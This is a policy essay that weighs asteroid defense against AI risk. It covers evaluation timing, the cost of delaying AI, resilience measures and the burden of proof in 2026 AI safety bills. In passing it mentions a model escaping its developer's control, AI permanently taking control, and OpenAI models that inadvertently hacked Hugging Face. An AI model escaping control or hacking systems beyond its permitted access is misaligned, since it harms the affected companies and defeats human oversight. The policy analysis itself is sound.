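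The timing of tests matters too. Most rules focus on a model's release, but the policy researcher Helen Toner told Axios that people could misuse an unreleased model inside the company, or it could leak. Toner suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, for instance every three months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's second essay on pacing includes a proposal for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. That would be a fairly easy way to learn more, although it would give outsiders access to trade secrets.

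Some uncertainties are not worth resolving quickly. The impact energy at which global effects begin greatly affects the estimated risk, but Congress has already told NASA to find objects down to 140 meters. That includes any object that could plausibly cause global effects through dust and soot, so a better estimate might not change the search. It would matter more to a government deciding how much food to store.

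### When a precaution adds risk

A measure that reduces one danger can increase another. The clearest example in planetary defense is nuclear explosives. A spacecraft would detonate one near the asteroid, vaporizing part of the surface, and the escaping material would push the asteroid the other way. The *TTX5 reference sheet*, a handout for an asteroid exercise, notes that nobody has demonstrated this method on an asteroid and that treaties restrict it.

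The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute lists several ways such a program could make conflict more likely. It might violate the Outer Space Treaty or weaken the taboo against nuclear weapons. It could also conflict with disarmament, though this would matter only in future decades, if countries had far fewer nuclear weapons than now. Baum proposes weighing these effects and the asteroid risk in a single framework.

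A rough calculation shows that a very small increase in the risk of war could outweigh the benefit of a permanent nuclear program against asteroids. After surveys, the remaining chance of an impact by an asteroid over 1 kilometer wide is about 1 in 14 million per year. Suppose the program removed all of that risk, and that a nuclear war would be about as bad as the impact. The program would then do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of war by more than 1 in 14 million. Hellman's lowest estimate of the chance of full-scale war from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis was 0.02% a year. Raising that chance by one part in 2,800, a change too small for anyone to measure or rule out, would cancel the program's benefit.

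The result is very different once astronomers have found a real threat. If a 1-kilometer asteroid had a 10% chance of hitting Earth, a mission certain to deflect it would have to raise the chance of nuclear war by ten percentage points to be as dangerous as doing nothing. This favors designing the mission in advance but leaving out the explosives until they are needed, although a comet might not leave enough time to add them.

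Slowing down AI involves a similar comparison. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million more deaths. To offset those deaths, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points, counting only people alive today. If the catastrophe would instead kill a tenth of humanity, the delay would have to lower its chance by ten times as much, 0.75 points, so the answer again depends on the unknown death toll.

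The other danger is that a less careful developer takes the lead. Suppose a careful company could lower the risk from its own systems from 5% to 3% by slowing down, but a rival whose systems carry a 10% risk might then overtake it. If the company would otherwise have stayed ahead, slowing down reduces the total risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 29%. In practice, the three risks and the chance of being overtaken are all matters of opinion.

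Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how to manage this danger. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so companies can lower it without giving up the technology. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland reasons that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. The case for a pause therefore depends on whether China would agree to one, which researchers cannot determine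 by modeling AI systems.

### Measures that help whatever the risk

Some measures are worth taking whether the risk is large or small. Food reserves would help after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or an ordinary crop failure, so a government can justify them without estimating how likely any one of these is.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this test to AI by preferring policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Restrictions on developing AI fail the test because they cause large losses if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that concentrating control of powerful AI would make society more fragile. Their approach suits the risk of misuse particularly well, because better software security protects hospitals from criminals whether or not they use AI, and early detection of new diseases is valuable wherever the diseases came from.

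People who worry much more about AI support many of the same measures. The second half of Anthropic's framework covers societal resilience, including disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure. Anthropic argues that this work should start now because these take years to build and nobody can create them during a crisis.

But a measure can help at every level of risk and still be far from sufficient. If resilience cut the risk by a fifth, a 0.1% risk would fall to 0.08% and a 20% risk to 16%. Few people would accept a 16% chance of catastrophe because the policy that reduced it to that level had other benefits. Stockpiles and secure software would do little against a system that had permanently taken control. Someone who thinks a high risk is plausible therefore needs additional measures, and most of those available, such as limits on development, look wasteful if the risk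 is low.

Supporters of restrictions can reduce this conflict by making the restrictions conditional. A law could let companies develop AI but allow the government to stop a particular model when there is evidence of danger. The dispute would then be about how much evidence the government needs and who has to produce it.

### Who has to prove what

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's law (50 people or $1 billion). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

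The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order and make the case itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

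Other proposals from 2026 place the burden differently:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Proof of a foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Homeland Security bill | The Department of Homeland Security | A judgment that the system is capable of "catastrophic harm" |
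| OpenAI's blueprint | Not the government evaluator | Liability for severe harm would follow release |

CFO Dive describes the power in the FRONTIER Act. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the Homeland Security bill, which lawmakers introduced after OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline for testing it.

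The case for making the government prove its claims starts with the risk of abuse, because an official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so to punish a critic or favor a competitor. Anthropic's users had recently lost access to its models over a concern the company considered mistaken, and the Commerce Department reversed itself within weeks. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and that courts can act quickly in emergencies, as they do for dangerous workplaces and chemicals. The government would keep its national security powers and export controls. He also accepted that the standard must not be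 so high that nobody ever uses the power.

This position fits Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. If being unable to rule out a catastrophe were enough to justify restrictions, officials could ban almost any new technology.

Critics reply that ordinary rules of proof are unsuited to irreversible harm. A court that is slow to close an unsafe factory can still close it later, but it cannot undo a permanent loss of control over AI. Mowshowitz therefore wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue about it in court afterward. The government would also have little evidence of its own, because its best information about a company might come from an evaluator that the company had chosen. The draft would let the company pay the evaluator and would not require the evaluator to have a license. Nathan Calvin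 of the advocacy group Encode, cited by Hashim, objected that the draft requires the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use.

A rule that requires danger to be "imminent" can also delay action too long. The warning about 2024 YR4 was useful because it came almost eight years before the possible impact. Under such a rule, no one could have acted until most of the options were gone. For AI, the evidence may never point to a particular date, especially if people lose influence gradually.

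The amount of proof required should depend on the size of the catastrophe. Suppose that blocking a model for a few months costs its developer and users $1 billion. At $10 million per life, saving 50 people is worth $500 million, so blocking the model would not be worthwhile even if the deaths were certain. Saving 800 million people is worth $8,000 trillion, which would justify blocking the model even if the probability of those deaths were one in eight million. The draft sets a low threshold for harm but demands strong evidence, which is reasonable for a local disaster but much too strict for a global one. But a standard of one in eight million would be useless too, because no developer could show that a model was that safe, so the government could block every model.

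Under Anthropic's June framework, the government could respond to an imminent catastrophic risk with temporary measures that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. This possible compromise is close to what Mowshowitz wants, and it limits the harm from a false alarm. In October Anthropic promised to rewrite the parts of its draft that override state laws, and Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds as well.

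A temporary order helps most if the evidence improves before it expires. A few more weeks of observations usually settle whether an asteroid will hit. But tests of an AI model may still be inconclusive when the order expires, and the court would then have to decide whether doubt counts for or against the company.
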